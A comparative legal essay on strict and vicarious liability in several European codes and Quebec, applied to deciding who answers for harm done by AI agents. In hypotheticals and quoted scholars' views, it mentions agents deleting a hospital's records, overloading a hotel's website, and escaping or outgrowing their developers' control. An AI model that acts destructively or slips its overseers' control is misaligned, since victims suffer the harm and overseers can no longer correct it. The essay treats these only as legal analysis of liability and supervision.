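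It seems odd that a very young child can be the guardian of a stick while a boy of eleven cannot be the guardian of a gun. One explanation is that a gun is harder to control. Another is that the boy with the stick had injured someone else, while the boy with the gun was the victim. Making him the gun's guardian would have released the people who left it within his reach from liability. Either way, an owner can't count on escaping liability by letting someone get hold of a thing they are unable to handle.

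### Italy, Belgium, Quebec and the Netherlands

Italian law is close to French law. Article 2051 of the Italian code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their custody unless they prove an external cause. Italian judges long disagreed about whether this was a presumption of fault. In 2022 the United Sections of the Corte di cassazione, the country's highest civil court, confirmed in judgment 20943 that it was not. According to the official summary in the court's *Rassegna mensile giugno 2022* (2022), the victim must prove that the thing caused the damage, and the custodian's diligence is irrelevant.

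The custodian is whoever has effective power over the thing. According to a paper from the Corte d'appello di Bari, judges look for this power case by case, and it need not match custody in the technical legal sense. People with no property right in the thing can therefore count as custodians. In a 2024 case included in summaries collected by Sapienza Università di Roma, the Cassazione held that a factual relationship with the thing is enough, and that a professional hired to keep a workplace safe had a power equivalent to custody. A safety consultant in Italy may therefore take on liability along with the job. Consultants who only write reports are presumably less exposed than those who can order the machines to stop, which gives consultants a reason to prefer the more limited role.

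Belgian courts followed *Teffaine* in 1904 but added a requirement that the thing be defective. The rule is now in article 6.16 of the new Book 6 of the Belgian Civil Code, which has applied since 1 January 2025. It makes the guardian of a corporeal thing liable without fault for damage caused by a defect in it. Thiry, in *La responsabilité du fait des choses au sens large*, quotes the article as defining the guardian as the person with a "non-subordinate" power of direction and control. An employee who works a machine under orders lacks that power. Pütz, Goffaux and George, in *Manuel de droit de la responsabilité civile*, a textbook on the earlier law, add that guardians could not escape liability by showing that somebody else had caused the defect. The rule is also limited to "corporeal" things, which Meunier (2026), in *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en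 crise les régimes classiques*, reads as excluding anything that is not a physical object.

In Quebec, article 1465 of the Civil Code makes the custodian of a thing liable for injury caused by the thing's "autonomous act", unless the custodian proves that he or she was not at fault. An act is autonomous if the thing causes the injury without a person directly guiding it. A parked car that rolls down a hill qualifies, but a hammer that someone swings does not.

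Dutch law starts from possession rather than control. Article 6:173 of the Civil Code makes the possessor of a movable thing liable if the thing falls below the standard people may expect of it and such a failing is known to create a special danger. If a business uses the thing, the business is liable instead. The possessor has a defence if he would not have been liable under the ordinary rules on fault even if he had known of the danger as soon as it arose.

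Suppose a café's parasol snaps on a calm day and injures a customer. A crack had formed inside the pole over the winter without the café knowing. In France and Italy, the café pays. In Belgium, it pays if the customer can prove there was a crack. In Quebec, it has a good chance of avoiding liability if it can show that it inspected its parasols regularly and that no inspection would have revealed the crack. In the Netherlands, if such cracks are a known danger, it pays even if its inspections were perfect, because a café that knew about the crack would have removed the parasol. The Dutch café would avoid liability if a falling branch had cracked the pole a second before it snapped, because even a café that knew about the crack would have had no time to act.

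| System | What the victim has to prove | How the defendant can escape | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | The thing caused the harm | An external cause, or a transfer of guardianship | Strict |
| Italy | The thing caused the harm | An external cause, or lack of effective power over the thing | Strict |
| Belgium | A defect in a corporeal thing caused the harm | Showing that someone else was guardian, or that the defect did not cause the harm | Strict, for defects only |
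| Quebec | The thing's autonomous act caused the harm | Proof of no fault | Supervision-defence |
| Netherlands | The thing fell short of the expected standard, creating a known kind of danger | Showing that even someone who knew would not have been liable | Capacity |

The Dutch rule is the closest of these to a capacity rule, since it excuses a possessor only when knowing about the danger would have made no difference. It is harsher than an ordinary capacity rule in one respect: it ignores whether the possessor could reasonably have discovered the danger. This gives him a reason to look for defects that no court would have blamed him for missing. In Quebec the custodian has a stronger reason to keep inspection records, because they might win the case. In France and Italy inspections help the custodian only if they prevent accidents.

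### When nobody takes over

*Franck* is hard to place in the French row of the table. On its face, the judgment applies an actual-control rule, because the doctor stopped being liable when he lost control of his car. Under that rule alone, anyone who lost control of their property could avoid liability. But the thief had gained the control that the doctor lost, so the case is also consistent with a narrower rule, under which a guardian remains liable until someone else takes control. The court's wording supports the wider rule, since it refers only to what the doctor had lost, but the facts required only the narrower one.

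Telling the two apart requires cases in which the guardian lost control and nobody gained it. Under article 1243 of the Code, the owner of an animal is liable even if it had strayed or escaped. The owner of a runaway horse therefore pays even though nobody controls it. A defendant could argue that because the drafters mentioned escape only for animals, escape releases the guardian of anything else. The lecture notes from Orléans call the passage awkward for the courts, which had to avoid mentioning it when they made guardianship the general test.

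The courts have nonetheless reached much the same result for other things. Brochu describes a woman who got out of her car to go into her garage and was injured when the car moved. Nobody was driving it, but in 2006 the Cour de cassation approved a decision that she was still its guardian, because as owner she was presumed to have kept guardianship and she had not proved that she had lost it. The case is an imperfect test because it arose under the special statute on road accidents and the guardian was also the victim. Trichard's case points the same way, because his seizure left nobody in control of his car at the moment of the crash.

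A second set of notes, the Université d'Orléans' *Les régimes spéciaux de responsabilité délictuelle du fait de certaines choses*, also supports the narrower reading. According to the notes, a guardian escapes liability only by proving an external cause or a specific ground such as a transfer, and losing control alone is not enough. They add that the guardian's power to prevent the accident is often only "virtual". French courts speak of actual control, but they regularly hold people liable who could not have prevented the accident when it happened.

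*Franck* is better understood as moving liability than as abolishing it. This was little help to the postman's family, because nobody could find the man who was now liable. They were in the same position as they would have been under a true actual-control rule. French legislators have since addressed this problem for cars by requiring the vehicle's insurance to cover even an unauthorised driver, but it remains for other things.

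The judgment also weakens the owner's incentive to prevent theft. Once a thief has taken the car, the owner is no longer liable as guardian, even if he left the key in the ignition. A victim could still sue him for ordinary fault but would have to prove that he was careless and that his carelessness caused the thief's accident. Car owners still have a reason to lock up because they want to keep their cars, but a workshop owner has no such reason to secure old gas cylinders behind the building that nobody would miss.

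Judges could have avoided this without any change to the Code. The Cour suprême du Cameroun oriental applied the same French article in *Arrêt N° 119/P du 8 février 1972* (1972). A man had lent his car to a friend, whose nephew stole it from the friend's home and caused an accident. The owner argued that he was no longer guardian, but the court held him liable because he had been grossly negligent. This comes closer to a capacity rule, since an owner who could easily have prevented the theft cannot use the theft to escape liability.

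Italian law leaves more room for the argument that control lapsed, because custody there depends on effective power. Another Sapienza Università di Roma collection includes a 2023 case in which the Cassazione applied that requirement to property seized in a criminal investigation. The state has usually taken over some of the owner's power in such cases, so the court can ask who now has it. When a thing has got away from its custodian, no one has that power any longer, and a victim would have to argue that the custodian kept it until the accident began.

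Under article 3:117 of the Dutch Civil Code, possession continues until someone else acquires the thing or the possessor evidently abandons it. An owner whose trailer breaks loose and rolls away is therefore still its possessor. The rule's weakness is that an owner can give up possession by abandoning the thing, for example by dumping a leaking drum in a ditch. The victim would then have to prove ordinary fault, which should not be difficult if anyone can find out whose drum it was.

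## Whether anyone is the guardian of an AI agent

A victim who wants to sue an AI agent's guardian must persuade the court that software is a thing, and then show who had the use, direction and control of it. The developer, the host, the deployer and the user may each have had a part. Both points are clearer for a leaking drum found in a ditch, because the drum is plainly a thing and somebody must have had it before it ended up there.

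### Whether software is a thing

Belgium's limit to corporeal things gives the clearest answer. Meunier traces it to a parliamentary amendment that added "corporeal" to clarify the bill of March 2023, which had referred just to "things".

The amendment confirmed an older rule that has a weak basis. George (2022), in *L'adaptation des régimes existants*, traces the rule to a single judgment about a person who died in an internment centre for lack of care. The claimant argued that the centre was a thing and that its bad organisation was a defect. In 1972 Belgium's Cour de cassation disagreed, because the centre included services that depended on human intervention. George suggests that the staff's fault may have been the real cause of the death, in which case the judgment has little to do with software. Two other Belgian scholars, Jacquemin and Hubin, argue that people can monitor, direct and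 control some intangible goods, which is all that guardianship requires. This is persuasive for AI, since a developer can watch a model on its own servers far more closely than a farmer can watch a tractor he has lent to a neighbour. In 2022 George still expected lawyers to rely on Belgian property law, where "thing" includes incorporeal things, but the amendment has since ruled out that argument for pure software.

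A physical object that contains software can still have a guardian. Belgian courts treat an object that incorporates another as one "complex thing" if outsiders would see it as a single whole, so a self-driving car and its software can be one thing with one guardian. George calls this embodied AI and contrasts it with disembodied AI, which isn't part of a physical object. Suppose the same model drives a forklift in a warehouse and also places the warehouse's orders. If a defect makes the model drive over a visitor's foot, the forklift's guardian is liable without fault. But nobody is liable as guardian if the same defect makes it cancel a small supplier's contracts, even though the same people had the same control over the model.

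The French Code refers only to "things", without saying what kind. According to Editions ENI's *Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA*, a chapter in a practitioners' handbook, French courts are very reluctant to apply the rule to incorporeal things, though some scholars think they should. The chapter adds that a draft reform would have limited the rule to corporeal things but the final text did not, so the question remains open. It also rejects suing over the server instead of the software because, although the server is corporeal, the harm comes from the algorithm stored on it.

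Le Club des juristes (2024), a French legal think tank, argues that the rule could cover AI systems, but that victims would have to prove the system was abnormal and played an active part in the damage. This could be difficult with a complex algorithm. French courts don't require that proof when a moving thing hits the victim, so whether victims need it may depend on whether courts treat an agent that deletes files like a moving object or a stationary one.

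Quebec lawyers face the same question, because their Code requires an "autonomous act" of the thing. Vermeys (2018), in *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, notes that they have traditionally taken this to mean autonomous movement. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian easily qualifies, but a chatbot that defames someone may not. Vermeys would include the chatbot, because the Code's article doesn't mention movement and courts can apply an old text to a new invention if the text's purpose and wording allow it.

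### The oxygen cylinders

If software is a thing, the court still has to identify its guardian. In Meunier's account, the developer chooses the design and the training data, the deployer connects the system to its business and may train it further, and the user's requests influence each result. Meunier concludes that none of them has use, direction and control at once.

Data protection law has a similar problem because it holds responsible whoever determines the purposes and means of handling personal data. These correspond roughly to direction and control in guardianship. Poullet (2021), in *Le robot face à son juge*, thinks that someone who flies a security drone over his own land is probably responsible for its recordings, because he chose the purpose. But Poullet doubts whether the owner of a smart car is responsible for data that the manufacturer controls. Responsibility may have to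 be shared for a surgical robot that surgeons have trained further with their own data.

French courts had to make that choice long before AI. Cylinders of compressed oxygen exploded during delivery, injuring people. The carrier had physical possession of the cylinders but could not know or change what was happening inside them. In the *Oxygène liquide* judgment of 1956, the Cour de cassation held that before treating the holder as guardian, judges had to ask whether he had the power to monitor and control all the elements of the cylinders. That test shifted guardianship from the carrier to the manufacturer.

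Lawyers now explain the case using a distinction associated with the scholar Berthold Goldman, who had written a 1946 thesis on how to identify the guardian. The guardian of a thing's structure is liable for harm caused by its internal properties, and the guardian of its behaviour is liable for harm caused by how someone uses it. The manufacturer is therefore liable if a cylinder bursts because the metal is flawed, while the carrier is liable for dropping a sound cylinder on somebody's foot. The distinction is meant for things with a dynamism of their own, meaning their internal forces can cause harm even when nobody mishandles them.

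An AI agent seems to fit that description, but lawyers divide guardianship of it differently. Editions ENI would make the designer guardian of the structure and the user guardian of the behaviour. The proposal that Le Club des juristes reports would make the hardware manufacturer guardian of the physical structure and the software developer guardian of the behaviour, meaning the algorithm. If an agent misreads an instruction and wipes a hospital's records, the developer would be liable on both views, as guardian of the structure on the first and of the behaviour on the second. But if the hospital gave a reckless instruction, the first view would make the hospital liable, while the second doesn't obviously make it a guardian of anything. The first view is more useful for software agents, because their hardware is rarely to blame.

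Meunier rejects the distinction for systems that learn, because nobody can tell whether a wrong result comes from the original model or from the data it processed in use. The objection is serious but probably goes too far. Investigators can give an untouched copy of the model the hospital's instruction a thousand times, whereas they cannot repeat the explosion of a cylinder. If the copy wipes the records in 300 runs, the model is a likely cause. If it never does, the cause is more likely to be something the hospital added. The test requires somebody to have kept the original version, the instructions and a record of what the agent could see. It works less well for an agent that has been learning in use for a year.

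Meunier also considers making the parties joint guardians, each liable to the victim for the whole loss and free to recover a share from the others. The victim would then not have to choose between them. The 2010 Belgian judgment Meunier cites is a weak precedent because it made an association of flat owners the guardian of a building's common parts, and the association is a single legal person. The French cases on the couple's lawnmower and the felled tree are closer, but the people in those cases had similar powers over the thing, unlike a developer and a hospital.

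Structural guardianship is attractive for preserving the incentive to keep control because the manufacturer was liable even after the cylinders had left its possession. A developer liable on the same basis could not escape liability by giving up its power to supervise the agent.

### Four ways of running an agent

The parties' powers depend on how the agent is set up. In each row of the table but the last, a travel agency uses an agent to book hotel rooms. In the last row, the developer is testing its own agent.

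| Set-up | Who can change the model | Who sets the tasks | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model served from the developer's computers | Developer | Agency | Developer and agency |
| Model downloaded by the agency | Agency, for its own copy | Agency | Agency and its host |
| Integrator's agent on another firm's model | Model's developer | Integrator and agency | All three |
| Agent in the developer's research environment | Developer | Developer | Developer and any outside host |

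Suppose that in the first set-up the agent sends a small hotel so many requests that its website goes down for a weekend. The agency decided what the agent was for and profits from the bookings, and both factors counted against the employer in the ladder cases. But the developer never handed the model over, and it may filter requests, read logs and enforce rules of use. The developer is therefore much less like the supermarket, whose customer became guardian of the trolley because the shop left him alone with it. A French court that accepted the distinction between structure and behaviour could hold the agency liable if the agency had told the agent to check every room every minute, and the developer liable if the agent had done so without being told. If the developer let the agency switch off the filters and train its own version, guardianship would shift from the developer towards the agency.

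In the second set-up, the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. The agency now has the use, direction and control of its own copy. Under *Franck*, the stolen car case, publication probably ends the developer's guardianship of the agent's behaviour. The developer has a stronger argument than the doctor had, because it deliberately handed control to someone the victim can usually find.

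It may not end guardianship of the structure. The agency can open the file, which the carrier could not do with the cylinder, but it will find billions of numbers that nobody can read. Vermeys quotes the French jurist Jean Carbonnier, who thought that a guardian must be able to master all the elements of a thing, perhaps including its "internal secrets", because only then can he prevent the damage. On that test, the agency falls short. However, it can test the model for months, retrain it and limit what it can reach, and the carrier could do nothing comparable. The developer's case improves if it published its own test results and warned of known dangers, since the owner of the faulty tractor remained guardian of its structure after handing it over without a warning. It also improves if the agency has retrained the model heavily. A developer that wants to shed guardianship therefore has one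 useful incentive, to tell users what it knows, and one harmful incentive, to publish a model it could have kept under supervision. (EU product law has its own rules on open-source software.)

In the third set-up, an integrator has built the booking agent on a model it rents from another developer. The integrator writes the standing instructions, connects the agent to email and payment systems and decides how much it may spend without approval. George asks whether the designer, the integrator or the operator of such a program is its guardian and finds no easy answer. The Belgian idea of a complex thing suggests treating the agent as a whole, because the hotel sees one agent rather than a model with connections attached. The integrator is the most likely guardian if it runs the agent as a service. If it installs the agent on the agency's systems and hands over the settings, guardianship probably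 passes to the agency.

The model's developer could again be a guardian if it can replace the model overnight. An integrator that can keep the old version until it has tested the new one has real control over the model its agent runs on, and one that can't is closer to the carrier. A developer that wants to avoid guardianship therefore has a reason to let integrators freeze a version. This is also good engineering practice, but a frozen version doesn't receive safety fixes.

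The guardian is easiest to identify in the fourth set-up, where a developer runs an agent in its own research environment. The developer owns the model, sets the tasks and can change or halt the agent. The researchers who type the instructions don't become guardians, because they work under orders. Renting computers from a host should make little difference, since the host doesn't choose what the agent does. The developer could transfer guardianship by sending the agent to an outside testing firm that picks the tasks and runs them on its own machines without the developer's supervision. Otherwise, the developer is the guardian if software counts as a thing at all, and its best argument against this would be that the agent had escaped its control.

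### Remote access, updates and a stop function

A cautious lawyer might advise the developer of the booking agent to cut every connection with it after the sale. Whether this is good advice depends on which connections make a developer the agent's guardian.

A stop function alone probably doesn't make a developer the guardian of an AI agent. It gives the developer one part of control, but neither use nor direction, and the agency usually has a stop function too. If being able to stop a thing were enough, an electricity company would be the guardian of every appliance it powers. The hire company's employee could presumably have told the tourist on the quad bike to stop, but the tourist was still the bike's guardian.

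Updates are stronger evidence, because a developer that changes the model while the agency is using it is exercising power over its internal properties, and the agency may not know about the change. In Belgium, according to George, the guardian is the person who had power over the thing when the damage arose, not when the defect did. A developer that built a defective model and had no further involvement can therefore argue that it was not the guardian, but this will be much harder for one that was still sending out updates on the day of the accident.

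Remote access decides who the guardian is under the test George proposes for AI. The Belgian reform draft presumed that the owner of a thing was its guardian, but George objects that this works badly for cloud computing, because the owner of the hardware may have little influence over what the system does. The presumption could make the user of a self-driving car liable because neither the software company nor the carmaker owned the car. George would ask instead who had the power to control, monitor and access the data and algorithms. The test is a sensible way to find the person who could have prevented the accident, but as an incentive it has the usual weakness of an actual-control rule.

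Belgian law is unclear on whether powers that a developer has but doesn't use make it a guardian. George reports that guardianship now depends more on intellectual power over a thing than on effective mastery of it. Meunier, however, cites a 1991 judgment requiring the power to be effective and continuous, and thinks nobody in the AI supply chain fully meets that requirement. A developer that can halt an agent but never monitors it may well be a guardian on George's account, but on Meunier's, monitoring the agent less gives it a better chance of avoiding guardianship.

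A court could remove most of this incentive by holding the developer liable as guardian of the structure, on the ground that it built something its customers cannot understand or correct. The developer would then be liable for the model's own failures with or without a stop function, and the stop function would save it money by preventing some of them. This would work only if courts applied the same rule to developers that publish their weights. Otherwise, a developer could still escape liability by publishing its weights, which gives up more control than leaving out a stop function.

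### The argument that nobody is guardian

Some scholars fear that no one will qualify as the guardian of an AI agent. George quotes Hubin and Jacquemin, who worry that people may be unable to monitor, direct and control an autonomous product that develops unpredictably, as a guardian is expected to do. They add that if AI one day surpasses human abilities, people may no longer be able to direct it intellectually, and liability for things could leave some victims without compensation. Meunier, writing in 2025–26, reaches a similar conclusion about systems that keep learning after release, because they can change their behaviour without human intervention. Editions ENI raises the same difficulty about liability for other persons, asking what happens when a system has improved its own program so much that even its creator has lost control of it.

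Vermeys considers treating the programmer as guardian, much as Quebec lawyers treat the supplier of electricity, but doubts this would work. An agent that learns will gradually go beyond its original programming, and the programmer then neither knows nor controls its calculations. The comparison with electricity may be better than Vermeys allows, since a supplier can cut off a current whose path it cannot predict.

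In these arguments, controlling an agent tends to mean controlling its reasoning. A court could reply that the power to set an agent's limits is control enough. Somebody decides which accounts the agent can open, how much it can spend, which machines it can reach and how long it runs before a person checks on it. They can do this without understanding the billions of numbers inside the model. The hospital's records, for example, were at risk because someone had given the agent permission to delete them.

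Existing law supports this reply. George notes that Belgian guardians, like French ones, cannot escape liability by pleading that they lacked technical knowledge, or even that they could not have known of the defect. Belgian lawyers also teach that every thing has a guardian unless it belongs to nobody. The Belgian reform draft defined the guardian of an animal by the same power of direction and control as the guardian of a thing. George does not think the rule on animals could apply to AI, but animals are also unpredictable and still have guardians, so unpredictability alone cannot prevent an agent from having one.

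The reply is strongest when one company sets all the limits, as in the research environment. It is weaker when the developer, the integrator and the agency each set some, because each can point to a limit that another failed to set. Courts would then have to make them joint guardians or decide whose limit mattered most for the accident. For a published model, the guardian would be whoever is running the copy, who may be anonymous or have no money. The reply also gives companies a reason to leave the limits to their customers, unless courts consider who could reasonably have set them as well as who did.

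Identifying a guardian would not be enough to establish liability in Quebec, where the guardian can escape it by proving the absence of fault. Vermeys expects users to prove this fairly easily, since a reasonably careful person can't be expected to master the complexity of a neural network. That is true of the network, but a court could also consider the limits the user set on the agent. A shop owner who has no idea how the agent works can still be careless in giving it the password to the company's bank account.

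## Liability for people one directs, and its extension to AI agents

If the shop owner had given the password to a bookkeeper instead of an AI agent, most legal systems would hold the shop liable for the bookkeeper's wrongs at work because the bookkeeper worked for the shop and took its orders. Nobody would need to identify the bookkeeper's guardian. This kind of liability suits AI agents in some ways, since it doesn't require a corporeal thing and applies even when employers have no idea what an employee is thinking. But it normally requires a wrong by the person under direction, and it often doesn't apply when the direction is loose.

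### Employers in four codes

Suppose a clerk at a property management company asks the electricity supplier to disconnect an empty flat but gives the wrong meter number. The pharmacy next door loses power for a weekend, and a fridge full of medicines spoils. The pharmacist has no contract with the management company, and the clerk can't pay for the loss.

Section 831 of the German Civil Code (BGB), in LawEuro's English translation, makes anyone who uses another person to perform a task liable for damage which that person "unlawfully" causes. The company avoids liability if it proves that it chose the clerk carefully and, where the job called for it, took care over the equipment and the direction of the work. It also avoids liability if the damage would have happened despite such care. Courts treat continuing supervision as part of choosing someone, since a clerk who was reliable when hired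 may not be reliable ten years later. This is a supervision-defence rule, because the company is liable for its own presumed carelessness rather than the clerk's.

French employers have no such defence. Article 1242 makes them liable for damage their employees cause in the functions for which they employ them. The article does let some people escape by proving that they could not have prevented the harmful act, but it gives this defence to parents and to craftsmen with apprentices, and leaves employers out. Article 2049 of the Italian code makes employers liable for the wrongful acts of their staff in the exercise of their duties, and it mentions no defence either. In Lyon or Milan the pharmacist has to prove that the clerk was careless, and the company's training records are irrelevant. (Employees who act outside their functions raise a separate problem about loss of control.)

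Dutch employers are also liable even if they were careful, but the Dutch code adds a test of control. Under article 6:170, the employer is liable for an employee's fault if the job increased the risk of that fault and their legal relationship gave the employer control over the conduct. The reference to the legal relationship suggests that control means having the authority to give instructions, whether or not anyone used it at the time. An employer therefore doesn't escape liability because a manager never looked at the clerk's disconnection requests.

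All these rules are stricter on the company than on the clerk. But if the supplier had printed the wrong number on the meter, and even a careful clerk would not have noticed, the company would probably owe nothing in any of the four countries.

### Proving care only at the top

The German defence used to work best for large companies. A shopkeeper who had hired her own delivery boy had to defend that choice. The directors of a large company had never met most of its workers, so German courts let the company prove only that its directors had carefully chosen and supervised the managers directly below them. If one of those managers then hired a drunk to drive a crane, the courts attributed the carelessness to the manager, not the company. Lawyers call this decentralised exculpation. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, accepted it before the First World War, and its West German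 successor, the Federal Court of Justice, did so again in 1951.

This can badly weaken a supervision-defence rule, as the example of the agent that might wipe a hospital's records shows. The developer in that example spent €3 million on control features because nothing less would satisfy the court. Suppose the court instead accepts proof that the board appointed a well-qualified head of safety. If the appointment costs €0.2 million and leaves the chance of an accident at 10%, the developer will spend only the €0.2 million, and the victims will bear the full expected harm of €10 million.

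German courts found ways around section 831. Under the general fault rule in section 823, they required the company itself to organise its business so that somebody competent supervised each level. A gap in that organisation was the company's own fault, however well it had chosen its managers. Courts also came to treat people in charge of an important part of the business as if they were its officers. Under section 31, a company is liable for its officers even if it selected them carefully.

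Claimants could also avoid the defence of careful selection by relying on a contract. Section 278 makes a party to a contract liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract as if the fault were its own, however carefully it selected them. In a case the Reichsgericht decided in 1911, a woman asked to see some linoleum in a department store, and two heavy rolls that a sales assistant had moved aside fell on her and her child. She had not bought anything yet, but the court held that her request had already created a relationship similar to a contract, so section 278 applied. The pharmacist had had no dealings with the property company and so could not use this argument.

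### Why loose direction pays

German and French law generally do not hold the company liable if the person who gave the wrong meter number was an independent contractor. Section 831 covers only people who have to follow the principal's instructions, and French courts look for the power to give orders about how to do the work. Suppose the property company stops employing clerks and pays a self-employed administrator a fixed fee to deal with its empty flats. If it checks her list of meter numbers every week and tells her how to correct it, it may prevent the accident. But it also starts to look like her employer, which makes it more likely to be liable to the pharmacist than if it never looked at the list. Arlen and MacLeod argue that holding American organisations liable only for their employees discourages them from taking control, and this argument therefore applies to the German and French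 codes too.

The rule is sensible because an independent electrician usually knows more about wiring than her client does, she carries her own insurance, and the victim can sue her. This reasoning is much weaker when the contractor has no money and the client could easily have checked the work.

Dutch law partly solves this problem. Article 6:171 makes a business liable for the faults of people who are not its subordinates but who carry out work for it as part of its business, whether or not it controlled how they did the work. In 2001 the Dutch Supreme Court limited the article to contractors whom an outsider would see as forming a unit with the client's business. An administrator who deals with a property company's empty flats probably qualifies, but an electrician who rewires its office does not. The company cannot avoid liability for contractors who qualify by leaving them unsupervised.

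### People in one's charge

Some people are in the charge of a person or organisation they do not work for. In the French case *Blieck*, an association looked after a man with a mental disability who was free to come and go during the day, and he set fire to a forest. The Civil Code made parents, employers, teachers and craftsmen liable for others, but did not mention associations. In 1991 the Cour de cassation held the association liable because it had agreed to organise and control the man's way of life on a permanent basis. Allowing him that freedom, presumably for good reasons, did not excuse the association. In 1997 the court's criminal chamber added that an institution in this position cannot escape liability by proving it was not at fault.

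The court tightened the liability of parents in the same year in *Bertrand*, a case about a twelve-year-old cyclist who collided with a motorcycle. Until then, parents could avoid liability by proving that they had brought up and supervised their child properly. As Scattolin (2025) explains in *Loi n° 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025*, the judgment replaced this presumption of fault with liability that parents can't avoid by proving good parenting. Only force majeure or the victim's own fault now releases them.

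But parents were liable only for children "living with them", a phrase the courts had trouble interpreting. Scattolin describes how they moved from asking where the child actually was to where the child legally lived. A child could count as living with his parents even after twelve years with his grandmother, if the family had arranged it privately. After a divorce, only the parent with whom a judge had fixed the child's residence was liable without fault. The other parent was liable only for proved fault, even if the harm happened during a visit.

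This rule reached the full court in a case about a boy convicted of starting forest fires. His official residence was with his mother. The appeal court held that his father was not liable, even though it found that the boy had been staying with him before and during the fires. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 678 B+R* (2024), its plenary ruling of 28 June, overturned that decision. Both parents are now liable as long as they exercise parental authority jointly, and this ends only when an administrative or judicial decision entrusts the child to someone else.

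The old rule also faced a challenge before France's Constitutional Council, where, according to the Conseil national des barreaux, its opponents argued that it encouraged the parent the child did not live with to lose interest in the child's upbringing. Probably few parents kept away from their children for fear of a lawsuit, but a company is more likely to consider liability when deciding how closely to supervise its software. The 2024 ruling is a useful model for such a company. Under an equivalent rule, a developer would remain liable for its agent until someone else formally took it over, however little contact the developer had with the agent in the meantime.

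A law of 23 June 2025 deleted the words about living with the parents. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would have released parents from liability if they had tried to prevent their child's offence, but the final text has no such defence. It is unclear whether the strict rule makes parents more careful. Scattolin notes that household insurance pays even when the child acted deliberately, which arguably relieves parents of responsibility. The 2025 law therefore lets the insurer recover up to €7,500 from a parent, but only once that parent's conviction for neglecting parental duties in connection with the harm is final. Scattolin doubts that this will achieve much, because the link between the neglect and the offence is hard to prove, many of the families are poor, and the insurer does not have to seek the money.

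Article 2048 of the Italian Civil Code makes parents liable for the wrongful acts of minor children who live with them, and teachers liable for pupils under their supervision, unless they prove that they could not have prevented the act. French courts have almost abolished this defence for parents. Read literally, the Italian defence would excuse absent parents, since a father 200 kilometres away cannot stop his son from throwing a stone. Italian courts avoid that result by considering the child's upbringing as well as supervision on the day, and they sometimes infer from the act itself that the upbringing was poor.

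This makes article 2048 close to a capacity rule. A court that applied it to an AI agent would consider whether someone could have stopped the agent at the time, as well as how the developer had trained the agent and what limits the deployer had set months before.

### Animals

Animals fall between employees and inanimate objects such as roof tiles. A dog can follow some instructions and find its own way of carrying them out, but it cannot breach a duty. Section 833 of the BGB makes its keeper liable for injuries and property damage without proof of fault, and the victim does not have to show that the animal's behavior fell below some standard. German courts explain this liability by the unpredictability of animals, which is the risk the keeper must answer for.

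An exception lets keepers of domestic animals that serve their occupation or livelihood avoid liability by proving that they supervised the animal carefully, or that the accident would have happened anyway. The legislature added this in 1908, largely to benefit farmers. As a result, a family whose spaniel knocks over a cyclist is in a worse position than a farmer whose sheepdog does the same. Applied to AI agents, the exception would give a defence to the property company but not to a pensioner whose agent books her train tickets. That seems the wrong way round, because companies run the agents that can do the most damage and are better able to supervise them.

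### Replacing the clerk with an agent

Suppose the property company replaces its clerk with an AI agent, which makes the same mistake about the meter. The pharmacist's medicines still spoil, but no employee made the mistake. The pharmacist now has to prove that the company itself was careless, for instance in choosing the agent, so the company has reduced its liability as well as its wage bill.

The Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, which advised the European Commission in 2019, wanted to close this gap through functional equivalence. It argued that a company that uses autonomous technology as it would use a human helper should be liable for the technology to the same extent as for the human. For example, if a hospital's surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction, the group thought the hospital should be liable even if it took every possible care.

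Functional equivalence doesn't guarantee that result, because it copies whatever rule a country already has. In Germany, the hospital could escape liability under section 831 by proving that it had carefully chosen and supervised a human surgeon, and presumably a robot too. The patient could rely on the contract and section 278 instead, but the pharmacist could not. In a comparative study of liability for AI, Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues list seven ways European rules on vicarious liability differ, including what triggers liability and whose conduct it covers.

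| Rule to be copied | What has to go wrong | Does proof of careful selection help the company? | Does loose direction help it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 831 BGB | An unlawful act by the helper | Yes | Probably |
| Section 278 BGB, within a contract | Fault by the helper | No | No |
| Article 1242, France | Fault by the employee | No | Probably |
| Article 2049, Italy | A wrongful act by the employee | No | Probably |
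| Articles 6:170 and 6:171, Netherlands | Fault by the employee or contractor | No | Not if the work is part of its business |

German scholars have debated whether courts could apply sections 278 and 831 to machines by analogy, since both sections refer to persons. Section 278 would help victims more, but it is harder to extend because it requires fault. Section 831 requires only an unlawful act, but it brings back the defence of careful selection. A deployer could then point to good reviews and a contract with a reputable developer, much as companies once pointed to the credentials of their senior managers. Courts would again need organisational duties to require more than that. The Expert Group proposed that operators should have to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it, and that producers should have to design their products so that operators can do all this.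 In its example, an aircraft's autopilot could, in very rare conditions, cause a crash unless the pilot disables the software. The airline has to learn about this feature and train its pilots, and the manufacturer has to alert the airline.

Gerhard Wagner, who holds that liability follows control, has doubted whether users should be liable for machines in this way at all. An employer can retrain a clerk, but only the manufacturer of a closed system can change how it behaves. This argument is strong for a self-driving car with a sealed computer. It is weaker for the property company, which decides whether its agent may send disconnection requests without a person reviewing them first.

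Beckers and Teubner (2021), in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*, accept vicarious liability only for software that makes its own decisions under uncertainty on someone's behalf, an arrangement they call digital assistance. The principal would be liable for the software's wrong decisions, as for those of a human assistant, and could not avoid liability by having selected the software carefully. Where nobody can separate the human contribution from the machine's, they would make the enterprise liable for the combined result. For harm from many interconnected systems, they propose collective funds. Their *Responsibility for algorithmic misconduct* gives the Panama Papers as an example of an inseparable combination. An international consortium of journalists used software to analyse a mass of documents about tax practices, and if such an investigation wrongly accused someone,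 it might be impossible to tell whether the software or a journalist had made the mistake.

The enterprise rule helps protect the incentive to supervise. Under digital assistance liability alone, a company that added a human approval step might be able to argue that the software no longer made the decision, and blame an underpaid reviewer. If the enterprise is liable for the software and the reviewer together, it doesn't matter which of them made the mistake.

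The American argument for the analogy relies more on the agent's lack of money. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the law can influence an AI system only through its principal, as with an employee who has no money. Lior thinks a court that compared AI systems to animals or products would still have to find the human in control. Finding that human is difficult when a developer, an integrator and a deployer each have some control.

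### Whether an agent can do wrong

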